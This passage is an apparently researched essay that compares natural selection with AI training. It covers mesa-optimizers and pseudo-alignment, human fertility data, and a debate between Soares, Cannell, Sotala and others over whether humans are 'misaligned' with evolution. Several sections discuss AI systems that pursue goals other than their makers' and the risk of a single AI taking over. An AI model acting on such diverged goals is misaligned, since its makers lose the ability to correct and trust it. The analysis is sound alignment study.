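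AI developers now use the idea on purpose. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) explains that changing a limited agent's reward can lead it to behave in ways its designer prefers, for example by adding bonuses for visiting unfamiliar situations.

### Getting an abstract goal into a genome

Even if fitness were the best goal for an animal to have, selection might be unable to give it that goal. Tooby and Cosmides write that goals such as "maximize your fitness" are "probably impossible to instantiate in any computational system". Taken literally, this is too strong, since anyone who has read a biology textbook could decide to maximise their inclusive fitness.

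The harder problem is that genes have to wire up a brain before it has learned anything. They can specify a receptor that responds to sugar and connect it to the circuits that control wanting. They can't easily connect those circuits to the brain's concept of fitness, because a newborn brain has no such concept and most brains never acquire one. People who do acquire it won't all store it in exactly the same brain cells, so the genes have no fixed place to connect to.

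Knowledge about the world also takes up a lot of space. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that a fairly complete description of basic grammar would fit in a couple of dozen pages. A summary of what scientists know about nutrition would take thousands of pages, and would probably still be less useful to an animal than its tastes.

A good objection to this argument is that people want some fairly abstract things. Rayo and Robson's list of ends includes prestige, which has no taste or smell. A person might get it by hunting well in one society and by publishing papers in another. Genes have somehow made people want it, perhaps by starting from simpler cues such as other people's attention. Some people also want to have many children, which is a much simpler idea than inclusive fitness.

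The encoding problem is therefore a matter of degree. Prestige and children have been visible to people in every generation, so selection has had a long time to make people want them. Inclusive fitness is not visible, and the explicit concept is so recent that selection has had only a few generations to favour people who care about it.

### The general form of the argument

The same reasoning can apply to any process that shapes a mind by its results. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call this outer process a "base optimizer". If it produces an inner system that is itself an optimiser, they call that system a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word they translate as "below".

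"Risks from Learned Optimization" counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. Most plants are not optimisers, because they only carry out responses that selection has already tuned. Humans do search in this way, which is why they can do things they were never selected to do, such as building computers.

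Hubinger and colleagues use a simple formula to suggest when an outer process will produce an inner optimiser. Suppose the environment contains N kinds of situation, and each requires a different response. The optimisation available for each situation is:

(P − f(x)) / N + x

- P is the total optimisation that the outer process can apply, in bits.
- x is what an inner optimiser contributes to whatever situation it is in.
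- f(x) is what it costs the outer process to build an inner optimiser that good.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and an inner optimiser that contributes 10 bits takes 400 bits to build. If there are 10 kinds of situation, ready-made responses get 100 bits each. Building the inner optimiser would leave 60 bits for each situation, plus the 10 it contributes, for a total of 70. If there are 100 kinds of situation, ready-made responses get only 10 bits each, and building the inner optimiser raises the total to 6 + 10, or 16. With these numbers, an inner optimiser is worth building once there are more than 40 kinds of situation. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions, but it gives a reason why animals that face varied problems might evolve to plan.

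Selection affects the goals of the minds it builds only through their results, and several goals can produce the same results. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a program that is trained in mazes and rewarded for reaching a door. During training, every door happens to be red. A program that wants to reach doors and one that wants to reach red things will behave the same way and get the same rewards. If they are then put in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the first will go to a door and the second, just as skilfully, to the furniture.

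A mind can do well on a selection criterion while wanting something else, and a change of environment can reveal this. Hubinger and colleagues call a goal "pseudo-aligned" if it agrees with the criterion on past training but not in every environment the system might meet. They call closing this gap "inner alignment". "Outer alignment" is the separate task of making the criterion match what the programmers intended. Evolution had no programmers, so only the inner problem has a counterpart in biology.

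In the maze, wanting doors and wanting red things earn equal rewards in training, so which goal the program ends up with depends on chance or on which is easier to learn. In the bird experiment, by contrast, the bird that wanted novelty scored far higher than the bird that wanted worms. Adding blue doors to the training would break the tie between the two maze programs, but testing the birds for longer in the same corridors would only have confirmed that novelty was the better goal there.

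Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution to illustrate, and to some extent prove, that selection can build minds that want something other than fitness, but they say in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy to withstand intense scrutiny. Whether trained AI systems acquire goals in this way is a question for experiments.

### When a proxy would converge on the criterion

In both economic models, selection would favour animals that wanted only descendants if animals reliably understood the world. But they would have to be well informed for many generations. A person who learns all about nutrition this year still likes sugar, because facts learned in one lifetime don't change inherited tastes.

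Long lives and an unchanging environment would also help an agent rewarded only for fitness. Singh and colleagues note that with enough time, adequate senses and a suitable learning method, such an agent would eventually learn to maximise fitness. But the mistakes an animal makes while learning also affect how many descendants it leaves, so a goal that speeds up learning can produce more descendants than one that would eventually lead to perfect behaviour.

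Variety in the environment also brings a proxy closer to the criterion. If our ancestors had regularly come across sweet foods that were bad for them, selection would have favoured a more discriminating taste. This works only for the kinds of variety that an animal's ancestors met, and our Pleistocene ancestors had no food like ice cream.

Finally, the new environment may last long enough for selection to catch up. If people with less of a sweet tooth had 1% more offspring, their inherited tastes would take several hundred generations, or roughly 10,000 years, to become the norm. Even then, people would have tastes suited to the food sold 10,000 years earlier rather than a desire for fitness.

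## How far do human desires depart from reproductive success?

By the 1980s, researchers who agreed that the human mind had evolved disagreed about what this implied for people alive today. Human behavioural ecologists, including William Irons, Paul Turke and Monique Borgerhoff Mulder, expected people's behaviour still to serve their fitness for the most part, because selection had made humans good at adjusting to their circumstances. Evolutionary psychologists, including Tooby, Cosmides and Donald Symons, expected only that people's mental mechanisms would be suited to past conditions.

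Behavioural ecologists expect that in modern societies richer people will usually have more children, and that couples who choose small families will have more descendants in the long run. Evolutionary psychologists expect people to keep dodging lorries, because large fast objects are still dangerous, but they don't expect behaviour to serve fitness where a cue no longer signals what it did when the response to it evolved. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, argues that a mind whose only rule was to maximise its offspring would be like a chess program whose only instruction was "win".

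Symons also denies that counting people's children can show what a trait is for. Fever probably helps the body fight infection, yet people with high fevers may have fewer children than people who never fell ill. He is right, but counting children is still the obvious way to measure how far people's behaviour departs from fitness. The biologist Austin Hughes, whom Tooby and Cosmides quote as an opponent, thought it weak to explain present behaviour by past advantages. Such explanations can become an excuse for any prediction that fails.

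### Wealth and children without contraception

In societies where couples don't deliberately limit their families, the evidence fits the behavioural ecologists' expectation fairly well. Irons found that richer Turkmen men in Iran had more children than poorer ones, and Borgerhoff Mulder found that Kipsigis men in Kenya who owned more land had more wives and more children. Sear, Lawson and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding variation in human fertility*, review research on such societies and report a clear positive relationship between wealth and fertility for both men and women.

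A man's status is only loosely related to his reproductive success. In 2016, Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined results from 33 non-industrial societies and found an average correlation of 0.19, which means status accounted for less than 4% of the variation in reproductive success. Over thousands of generations, an advantage of that size could still have been enough for selection to favour men who cared about status.

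People can reproduce successfully without wanting descendants. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, explain how a forager's body can regulate much of her fertility. Food is almost the only form of wealth among foragers, and a woman's hormones respond to how well she eats and how long she breastfeeds, so more food tends to mean shorter gaps between births. Foragers who wanted food, sex and the good opinion of their neighbours would have had a reasonable number of children without aiming for a particular number.

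Both camps can therefore explain the evidence from these societies. To distinguish between their explanations, we need evidence from a place where wealth no longer automatically leads to more children.

### Wealth and children in modern societies

Fertility has fallen almost everywhere as countries have grown richer. The official figures below are total fertility rates, which estimate how many children a woman would have if a given year's birth rates held throughout her childbearing years. The two averages and the figure for the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, come from Sear and colleagues.

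| Population | Children per woman |
|---|---|
| Hutterites, early twentieth century (married women) | Almost 11 |
| Average of 70 populations that did not limit births | 6.1 |
| Average of 70 populations that did | 2.6 |
| World, 2024 (United Nations estimate) | About 2.25 |
| United States, 2024 | About 1.6 |
| Sweden, 2024 | 1.43 |
| South Korea, 2024 | 0.75 |

These rates exaggerate the decline a little when women have the same number of children but have them later. But a population with low child mortality needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, and delay alone can't explain a rate as low as South Korea's.

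Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, reviewed evidence that in modern urban societies, people with more wealth, success and measured ability had fewer children. He called this pattern the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the field that explains social behaviour by its evolution. The only exceptions he found were people who had their children between about 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising. He pointed out that sociobiologists usually cited these people to support their theory.

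Later evidence has weakened Vining's claim, at least for men. Studies in the United States, Britain and the Nordic countries find that higher-income men have more biological children than other men, while higher-income women have fewer than other women. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compares brothers, using test results from 18 years of army conscripts. Men in the lowest ability group had 0.58 fewer children than brothers with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest group had 0.14 more. This is roughly the opposite of what Vining's account implies.

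Men differ little in how many children they have compared with how many they could afford. Very few rich Swedes have ten children, though they could easily feed that many.

Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, suggests that contraception has broken the old link between men's status and their number of children. He asked a representative sample of men in Quebec about their sex lives and their children. Status was unrelated to how many children they had, but strongly related to how many conceptions they would probably have caused without contraception, which he estimated from how often they had sex and with how many women. High-status men were still getting the sex that such men had wanted for thousands of generations, but it no longer led to more children.

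### Do small families pay off later?

A behavioural ecologist could reasonably object that these figures cover only the first generation, while fitness also depends on later ones. Parents who have fewer children can put more into each, and if those children grow up rich, they might have more children of their own. Having fewer children could therefore leave parents with more descendants in the long run.

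In 1995, Hillard Kaplan and his colleagues used data from 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether having fewer children leads to more grandchildren. Men from smaller families got more education and earned more, but did not have more children, so the men with the most children also tended to have the most grandchildren.

The best test so far follows a whole set of families in Sweden. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, started with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to trace their descendants up to 2009. Some already had great-great-grandchildren. The study estimated each person's fitness as:

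fitness = Σ r × v

Here r is a living descendant's relatedness to the original person (one half for a child, one quarter for a grandchild), v is the number of further children the descendant can expect at their age, and the sum covers all living descendants. Suppose a woman's children are past childbearing, and she has three grandchildren who can each expect 1.2 more children and four great-grandchildren who can each expect 1.8. Her fitness is 3 × 0.25 × 1.2 + 4 × 0.125 × 1.8 = 1.8.

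Children from small families did do better at school and at work. People from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families with seven or more, and incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. They were also much more likely to go to university. Some of the advantage lasted into their grandchildren's generation, and it was largest in families that were already well off.

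But people from small families did not have more grandchildren or great-grandchildren, and their descendants were no more likely to survive to 16 or to marry. Goodman and colleagues plotted fitness against number of children, and the line rose without bending, even at the largest families. The average person in the study had 1.7 children, far below the number that would have maximised their fitness.

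The study is observational, so couples who chose large families may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Its measure of fitness is also based on the assumption that birth and death rates will stay at their 2009 levels. Small families may increase reproductive success only after many more generations, or during some future disaster in which only the rich survive. People can always propose that the benefit will come a generation later, but the advantages in education and income were already shrinking with each generation.

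Jones and Bliege Bird (2013) point out in *The marginal valuation of fertility* that counting a person's children treats early and late births as equal, although in a growing population an early birth contributes more to later generations. They applied a measure that allowed for timing and risk to records of nineteenth-century women in Utah, and found that each extra birth added less than the one before. A woman with fewer, well-timed births could match one with more. This is a good reason not to assume that the largest family always has the greatest reproductive success. But timing doesn't support the case that small families have a reproductive advantage in modern Sweden, where Goodman and colleagues found that people from families of five or more children had their own first child slightly earlier, on average, than people from smaller families.

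### Why people stop at two

Low fertility does not by itself show that people have goals other than fitness. They might want as many descendants as possible but be mistaken about how to get them, or be unable to afford them. They might also be following local custom. These explanations can all be partly true, and the evidence for each is different.

The least likely explanation for people having fewer children than they could is that they misjudge how many they could raise. Symons points out that most people know they could have more, because they can see couples with ordinary incomes raising very large families, but few choose to do the same.

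Cost clearly matters. Kaplan and colleagues start from simple arithmetic:

number of children = parents' resources ÷ average investment per child

Kaplan and colleagues think that parents still respond to the rewards for skill as they did when skill led to grandchildren. For a forager, investing more in a child's skills would have improved the child's chances of surviving and having a family. In a rich country almost every child survives anyway, so most of the extra investment buys education and status. Suppose a couple there has 12 units to spend and a child needs 2 to grow up healthy. They could raise six children, but if they think each child needs 6 units for a decent start in life, with a good school and a separate bedroom, they will have two. Turke had suggested that people respond to a different outdated cue, the presence of relatives, so those who live far from their families feel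 short of help with childcare and have fewer children, however much money they have.

A couple who say they can't afford a third child are usually right, given what they want for the first two. The cost is a real constraint, but it is so high partly because they want their children to do well, not just to exist.

Family size is only a rough guide to how many children either parent wanted. Women in low-fertility countries tend to say they would like more children than they go on to have, according to Sear and colleagues. Some start late, after years of study or looking for the right partner, and then find it harder to conceive. On the other hand, nearly half of all pregnancies in Europe and the United States are unplanned. *What do men want* reviews evidence that men and women often differ over how many children to have.

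Sperm donation lets a man have children without most of the expense. In Britain, a donor can have children in up to ten families, so a few months of clinic visits might give him twenty children whom other people will pay to bring up. A man who cared only about his reproductive success would be eager to donate. Clinics turn many applicants away, but very few men apply. Jonathan Meijer, a Dutchman who did donate, had fathered at least 550 children by the time a court ordered him to stop in 2023. Cost and ignorance don't easily explain most men's lack of interest. They seem to want children they will know and bring up, which is a different goal from having as many as possible.

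Culture also shapes how many children people want. The Hutterites had almost 11 children per married woman when other Americans were having far fewer, and a genetic difference is very unlikely to explain this. They had large families because they believed God wanted them to, much as people elsewhere have fewer children partly because they want careers. A change in culture can therefore bring behaviour closer to what selection favours without making anyone want fitness itself.

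### How people recognise a sibling

So many desires affect family size that it is hard to isolate any one mechanism. Feelings about siblings are simpler. Selection for inclusive fitness favours helping siblings and avoiding having children with them, since children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene. But our ancestors could not observe genetic relatedness directly.

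In 2007, Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides reported a study of about 600 people that looked for the cues the mind uses to recognise siblings. They asked people how many favours they did for a sibling, whether they would donate a kidney to that sibling, and how disgusted they were by the idea of sex with them. One cue was having seen their mother look after the sibling as a newborn. Older siblings who had seen this were generous and felt strong disgust, however long the two had then lived together. Younger siblings can't have seen the older one as a newborn, and their generosity and disgust increased with the number of years the two had lived together.

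In an earlier study, the same team asked people how wrong they thought incest between siblings was. The longer people had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex, the more strongly they condemned it, even if the sibling was adopted or a step-sibling. Once the researchers allowed for the years spent together, it made no difference whether people believed the sibling was a blood relative.

The most famous evidence comes from Israeli kibbutzim, collective farms where children once grew up in small mixed groups instead of with their parents. In 1971, the sociologist Joseph Shepher reported that only 14 of 2,769 marriages among people raised this way were between members of the same group, and none of those 14 couples had spent all of their first six years together. Nobody had forbidden group members to marry each other, and many parents would have been pleased if they had.

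The number is less impressive than it looks, because someone with eight classmates of the opposite sex and 1,600 other possible partners would marry a classmate only about 0.5% of the time by chance, which is the rate Shepher found. But people usually marry someone they know, so chance may be too low a baseline. When Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai later interviewed 60 people who had grown up in kibbutzim, few reported disgust at the thought of sex with their classmates, and many remembered being attracted to some of them.

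Stronger evidence comes from Taiwan, where some families used to adopt a baby girl and raise her as their son's future wife. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had roughly 30% fewer children than couples who met as adults, and divorced more often. Poverty or resentment might explain some of this, but the effect was strongest when the girl had arrived before about age three, as one would expect if early closeness was the cause.

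These husbands and wives knew they were unrelated, and their families badly wanted grandchildren. Their knowledge did not stop a mechanism that normally prevents inbreeding from responding to its usual cue and lowering their fitness. This supports the claim that people are adaptation-executers better than low birth rates do, because it shows how a specific mechanism went wrong.

### Giant eggs and beer bottles

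Animals make similar errors. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that an oystercatcher, given the choice, will try to sit on an artificial egg far bigger than its own. Biologists call an object like this a *supernormal stimulus* because it produces a stronger response than the natural one. In Western Australia, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles, which have the colour and bumpy shine of a huge female.

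When a change of environment leads animals to prefer something that lowers their fitness, biologists call it an *evolutionary trap*. To show that one exists, they have to measure both the preference and the loss of fitness. Bruce Robertson and Richard Hutto did so in a study of olive-sided flycatchers in Montana, published in 2007. These birds like to nest among the scattered trees left after a forest fire, and selective logging leaves a forest that looks similar. The flycatchers preferred the logged forest to the burnt one, but their nests there were only about half as likely to succeed, probably because more predators lived there.

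A liking for open forest with standing trees is enough to explain the flycatchers' choice of nesting site. We don't need to suppose that they have false beliefs about how many chicks to expect, and neither culture nor the price of education can explain the choice. The study is better evidence about mechanisms than about goals, because it doesn't show whether a flycatcher represents a good nesting site as a goal in any rich sense.

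People make products that lead them, or their customers, to act against their own reproductive interests. Symons describes the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back, for a supply that lasted 12 hours. Heavy smokers passed up chances to earn food and goods, and poorer men were less likely to find wives. The desire to smoke came from chemicals acting directly on brain systems that had evolved for other purposes.

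Biologists look for traps like these, so examples are easy to find. We can't infer from a list of striking errors how often animals go wrong, and most birds that choose a nesting site by its appearance presumably choose a good one.

### Objections to evolutionary psychology

Showing that people don't maximise fitness is much easier than showing which mechanisms they have instead. Critics of evolutionary psychology mostly attack its claims about mechanisms. Lloyd (1999), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, examines one of the field's best-known results, which Cosmides obtained with a puzzle called the Wason selection task.

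The puzzle uses four cards and a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Each card shows on one side whether P is true and on the other whether Q is true, and people have to say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule. The right answer is the P card and the not-Q card. Most people miss the not-Q card when the rule is abstract. They do much better with "if you drink alcohol, you must be over eighteen", and check what the under-age person is drinking.

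Cosmides argued that people are good at such rules because selection gave them a mechanism for catching cheats, people who take a benefit without meeting the condition for it. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak thought instead that people learn general rules about permission from everyday life, such as "to do A, you must first do P". Cosmides claimed that her experiments ruled this out.

Lloyd replies that they did not. Cosmides had widened the definition of a cost to include meeting any requirement, which makes the two theories predict almost the same results. Lloyd gives the example of a rule that people may donate blood only if they are HIV-negative. This is clearly a permission, but being HIV-negative is not a cost to the donor. In Lloyd's view, Cosmides was relying on evolutionary theory to settle what the experiments had left open, without offering the kind of evidence that evolutionary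 biologists normally demand for an adaptation.

Cosmides and Tooby later produced better evidence that catching cheats is a separate ability. In 2002 they and their colleagues described a man with brain damage who reasoned normally about safety rules, such as wearing gloves to handle something dangerous, but badly about rules of exchange. This is hard to explain if people use a single general ability to reason about permissions. But the case doesn't show that selection built the separate ability, because people can also acquire separate skills by learning, as they do with reading.

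Symons defends the field's methods by arguing that good design is itself evidence of an adaptation. We can tell that the lens of the eye is for focusing light without counting the children of people with blurred vision. The argument is strong for the eye, whose parts fit one another and their task precisely, but weaker for a mental mechanism that psychologists know only from questionnaires and card puzzles.

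A hypothesis about an adaptation also requires some knowledge of the conditions that shaped it, and we can learn little from stone tools and bones about how our ancestors chose partners or shared food. Living hunter-gatherers are an imperfect guide, because they differ greatly from one another and have histories of their own. Irons himself objected to the idea that everyone is adapted to a single ancestral environment.

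Symons replies that the phrase means the particular features of the past that shaped a particular mechanism, rather than a single place or period. These features can be quite different for eyesight and for jealousy. Researchers can be confident about some of them, for example that mothers nursed their babies, that sweet food was usually fruit, and that nobody took contraceptive pills.

Human evolution continued after farming began. Tooby and Cosmides (1989), in *Adaptation Versus Phylogeny*, say that agriculture, cities and contraception are too recent to have produced new psychological mechanisms. That is probably true of complicated mechanisms, but some inherited traits have changed since then. For example, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread widely in Europe and parts of Africa after people began to keep cattle. Selection could have adjusted the strength of an existing desire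 in the same time.

These criticisms weaken the explanations of why human desires diverge from reproductive success much more than they weaken the claim that the two diverge. Even if Cheng and Holyoak are right that people learn most of what they know about social rules from experience, people still don't learn to want as many descendants as possible. Similarly, if culture made Koreans want one child without any help from evolved modules, they still want one child. The evidence from Uppsala and Albuquerque doesn't depend on any theory of how people reason about cheating.

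### What people still want

Symons reports Tooby's remark that people since the invention of farming can't have been behaving too badly for their fitness, because there are so many more of them. Most people try hard to stay alive, and most want sex and, at some stage, a child. Even in the parts of western Europe where childlessness is most common, about three women in four become mothers, and nearly all of them go to great trouble to keep their children safe.

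These wants overlap heavily with what selection favours, much more than goals picked at random would. They became common because they led to descendants. Humans are therefore a poor example of a mind whose goals have nothing to do with the process that shaped it.

But people whose desires largely overlap with what favours reproduction can still have too few children to replace themselves. If South Korea's birth rate stayed at its 2024 level, every 100 people would be followed by about 36 in the next generation and 13 in the one after. Koreans still care about sex, children and survival, but they also care about work, housing and their children's exam results, and they have reliable contraception.

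Selection seems not to have given people a strong desire to have as many descendants as they can. Someone who misses lunch is hungry by mid-afternoon, and a couple with no children may long for a child just as strongly. Very few parents of two feel a similar longing for a sixth child, and fewer still for a twentieth great-grandchild.

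## Can humans be said to have failed a goal of evolution?

AI researchers call a system *misaligned* if it pursues goals other than the ones its makers wanted. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar point about people. He argues that selection shaped apes for inclusive fitness, but when their descendants became clever enough to reason about fitness, they invented condoms instead of pursuing it. Several writers object to calling humans misaligned with evolution. Both sides mostly agree about sex, children and contraception, but they disagree about what should count as success.

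### A criterion without a goal

Evolution has no goals, so a couple who use contraception are not disobeying it. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), by the LessWrong user peralice, makes this objection but also suggests getting round it by comparing evolution with a *loss function*, the measure of error that training reduces. A loss function has no goals either, but we can still ask whether a trained system ends up trying to minimise it.

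*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) is a written debate between Jacob Cannell, who defends evolution's record, and a LessWrong user called TekhneMakre. Partway through, TekhneMakre stopped calling humans misaligned with evolution and instead distinguished two kinds of misalignment. An agent is "selection-misaligned" if a process selected it strongly for one thing and it pursues another. It is "values-misaligned" if another agent made it and it undermines that agent's goals. Humans can only be selection-misaligned with evolution, because evolution isn't an agent. An AI could be misaligned in either sense, because its makers have both a training criterion and hopes for the future.

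An AI could also be misaligned in one sense but not the other. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings, and it ends up caring about telling the truth even when users dislike the answer. Its goal differs from the criterion it was trained on, but its makers may be pleased with it. The example of evolution therefore can't show whether such a difference is bad for the makers.

Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything, but he doesn't find this reassuring, because an AI might decide that human wishes are too muddled to count as clear goals and ignore them as we ignore evolution. But unlike natural selection, which could not detect the use of condoms, people can notice when a machine does something they dislike and retrain it or switch it off, at least while it is weak enough.

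### Moths, soot and a moving criterion

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, argues that selection favours traits rather than fitness, which measures how strongly selection favours a trait. He imagines breeding peppered moths for a light colour, starting with 100 moths in which 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the light variant. He lets all 36 light moths breed, along with 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 dark ones. This raises the light variant's share to 67.5% in the next generation.

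Sotala was breeding his moths for lightness, and it would be odd to say he was breeding them for fitness. The light variant had the higher fitness, but the dark variant would have had it if he had preferred dark moths.

When factory soot blackened English cities, dark moths became common because birds overlooked them. When the air got cleaner, light moths took over again. Sotala sees this as selection for one colour and then for another, with no single target throughout. He thinks selection likewise gave our ancestors many separate desires, including for sex, children and art, and that people today still pursue them all.

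He also doubts that contraception broke an old link between sex and children. Sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because parents also had to want to keep them alive, and some foragers have limited their families by infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to have smaller families than farmers, for whom they are useful. So modern couples may be weighing the same desires as their ancestors did. One critic replied that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through a dangerous and physically demanding pregnancy.

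Another critic pointed out that the moths' colours didn't change at random. Dark moths spread in sooty cities and light moths in clean ones because more of them survived to breed. Sotala's preference for light moths determined which variant was fitter, whereas in the wild the conditions for survival did. In both episodes, the fitter variant spread. Selection can even favour a rule that covers both sets of conditions, as in the Arctic fox, which grows a white coat for winter and a brown one for summer.

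The criterion often shifts in machine training too. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, improved partly by playing against earlier versions of itself, and a tactic that beats weak opponents stops winning once opponents learn to answer it. Sotala replies that AlphaGo's training always rewarded winning, whereas selection can reverse itself completely. Some bacteria evolve a poison together with its antidote. Once all the survivors are immune, selection favours bacteria that stop making the poison, and then those that also stop making the antidote, until making the poison becomes an advantage again. But we could just as well say that selection always favoured the bacteria that left more descendants. Developers usually change the criterion more for a chatbot than they did for AlphaGo, since they train it first to predict text and then to give answers that people or automatic tests rate highly.

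Sotala's description is still the better guide to what evolved minds want, because people do want children and status and have little interest in fitness, as it predicts. He takes some hope from this, because an AI trained to care about human well-being might keep caring about it, as people have kept caring about their children. But as in the maze with red doors, rewards for good behaviour would equally favour any other goal that produced the same behaviour.

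Sotala accepts that a trained goal may not carry over to new conditions. He objects only to the claim that evolution gives us strong reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become almost unrecognisable. He is right to object, since human desires still overlap a great deal with what selection favoured.

### Eight billion people

Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that humans are one of evolution's greatest successes. If a typical species of great ape scores 1 for its numbers, he writes, humans score more than 10,000. There are about eight billion of us and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. (The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for the point at which an AI's abilities carry over to new situations and its good behaviour doesn't.)

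Cannell also argues that if intelligent minds usually turned against reproduction, we should find traces of species that became intelligent and then died out, such as ruined cities built by early relatives of the elephant. We have found none, but this is weak evidence. Only one species is known to have developed advanced technology, so the lack of ruins may mean that very few species get that far. As he acknowledges, we also wouldn't be here if our ancestors had stopped reproducing.

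The main reply is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the species grows. TekhneMakre describes a gene that helps its carriers out-reproduce their neighbours but makes every member of the species a little less fertile. As an invented example, suppose carriers leave 5% more offspring than their neighbours, and everyone's fertility has fallen by 20% by the time the whole population has the gene. If offspring copy one parent, the gene goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 190 generations. By then, each generation is about 16% smaller than the last, so the species is heading for extinction.

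Less extreme versions of this happen in nature. A bush that evolves a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water, so trunks spread. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another and grow wood with energy they could have used for fruit. The whole population may then produce fewer seeds than the bushes did.

A commenter thought it absurd to count a gene as successful if it reaches every member of a species while reducing the species from a million animals to ten. Selection can't look ahead to avoid this result, absurd as it sounds. Cannell replies that groups and species also compete, so genes that ruin their carriers eventually disappear along with them. This does happen, but far more slowly than selection within a species, which acts in every generation, while a species usually lasts for many thousands. In a species with plenty of room to grow, judging a gene by its share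 of the population mostly agrees with judging it by the population's size, since a gene that spreads usually increases both.

Cannell's measure also has an odd result. There are roughly three times as many chickens as people, so by this measure chickens are more successful than we are. But there are so many chickens because people like eggs and meat, and we can't infer what a chicken wants from how many there are. TekhneMakre makes a similar point about humans. People developed farming and medicine for their own reasons, and a larger population was one result. To find out what people want, we should look at what they do when they have a choice.

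Cannell replies that it makes no difference to selection why an animal fails to reproduce. In many species, most individuals normally leave no offspring. But the reason matters if we want to know what a mind is aiming at. A young male gorilla driven off by a stronger rival couldn't have fathered more young by trying harder, whereas a healthy couple who avoid pregnancy for ten years could have had more children.

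Cannell is right that the human mind has so far greatly increased the number of humans. It would be wonderful if AI did as much for the things people care about. He thinks this is likely if there are many AIs, because a population can do well even when most of its members have odd goals. He is less optimistic about a single AI taking over the world, which he compares to one medieval person suddenly gaining magical powers. He estimates a 50% to 90% chance that the world would still score reasonably well on fitness afterwards, and admits that this leaves a high risk of disaster.

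### Traits, molecules and people like us

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about children in *A lot of people want kids*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine a safe treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other machinery and prevents every illness, and they say most parents would eventually want it for their children. They conclude that people care about having children and families, but hardly at all about their genes.

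*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that selection doesn't favour copies of a molecule either. DNA is cheap to make, so if making more of it were enough, cells would be full of spare copies. Instead, human red blood cells throw theirs away. Selection favours traits that pass to new individuals, whatever carries them. (There are exceptions, such as stretches of DNA that copy themselves within a genome.)

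The objection is correct, and it undermines the treatment example. If treated children could pass on their parents' traits through the new machinery, heredity would continue much as before. But the objection doesn't explain why so few men donate sperm, since donors pass on their traits as well as their DNA.

According to peralice, most people are at least partly "aligned" with passing on their genes, because they want a future with many people similar to themselves. But selection favours a person's own variants over their neighbours', while someone who simply wants humanity to continue doesn't mind whose children carry it on. TekhneMakre is revolted by the idea of a human race consisting only of copies of TekhneMakre, although that would be complete success as measured by relative frequency.

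The essay's most speculative suggestion, as peralice concedes, is that a stronger drive to reproduce might have led to fewer people. Selection could presumably have made us keener on babies but didn't, so being keener must have had a drawback. People less preoccupied with having babies may have had more time for their communities and for thinking about their surroundings, which eventually led to industry and a population explosion. A commenter asked how anyone could measure this, and contrasted it with births, which we can easily count to see that people are having far fewer children than they could.

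Our ancestors probably did face a trade-off of this sort, but it can't have involved selection for industry, which didn't exist yet. A past trade-off also doesn't mean the balance is still right. In the Swedish families described earlier, the people with the most children also had the highest long-term fitness.

### What each side measures

| What counts as success | Who uses it | How humans are doing |
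|---|---|---|
| A person's gene variants become more common than their rivals | TekhneMakre | Many people do much worse than they could |
| The species has many members | Cannell, and to some extent peralice | Extremely well so far |
| People still have the desires that selection favoured | Sotala | Well |
| People want fitness itself | Soares and Yudkowsky | Hardly anyone does |

Much of the dispute arises because writers use different measures. Relative frequency best describes what selection favours. Motives are more relevant to whether a mind will adopt its training criterion as a goal, and the human case shows that it may not. To judge how much harm that mismatch would do, it is more useful to look at results, and here Cannell's argument has merit.

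### Would partial caring be enough?

Soares separates a modest claim from a stronger one. The modest claim is that people trade fitness against other things they value. He asks whether you would swap your enjoyment of beautiful scenery for a mechanism that was better at finding safe places with plenty of food, if you stayed equally attractive to mates. He also asks whether you would agree to die so that something else could use your atoms to spread your genes as widely as possible. Refusing might only show a fear of death, but many parents would die to save a child, and hardly any would die to have a thousand more children. Sotala and peralice accept the modest claim.

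The stronger claim is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Soares thinks small differences between goals matter more as a mind gains options, because the best outcome for one goal is often far from the best outcome for another. On this view, a powerful AI would invent ways to get what it values without being kind, much as people invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

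Whether a little caring is worth anything depends partly on how an AI weighs its goals. Suppose it divides its resources between human well-being, with a weight of w, and something else:

value = w · log(x) + (1 − w) · log(1 − x)

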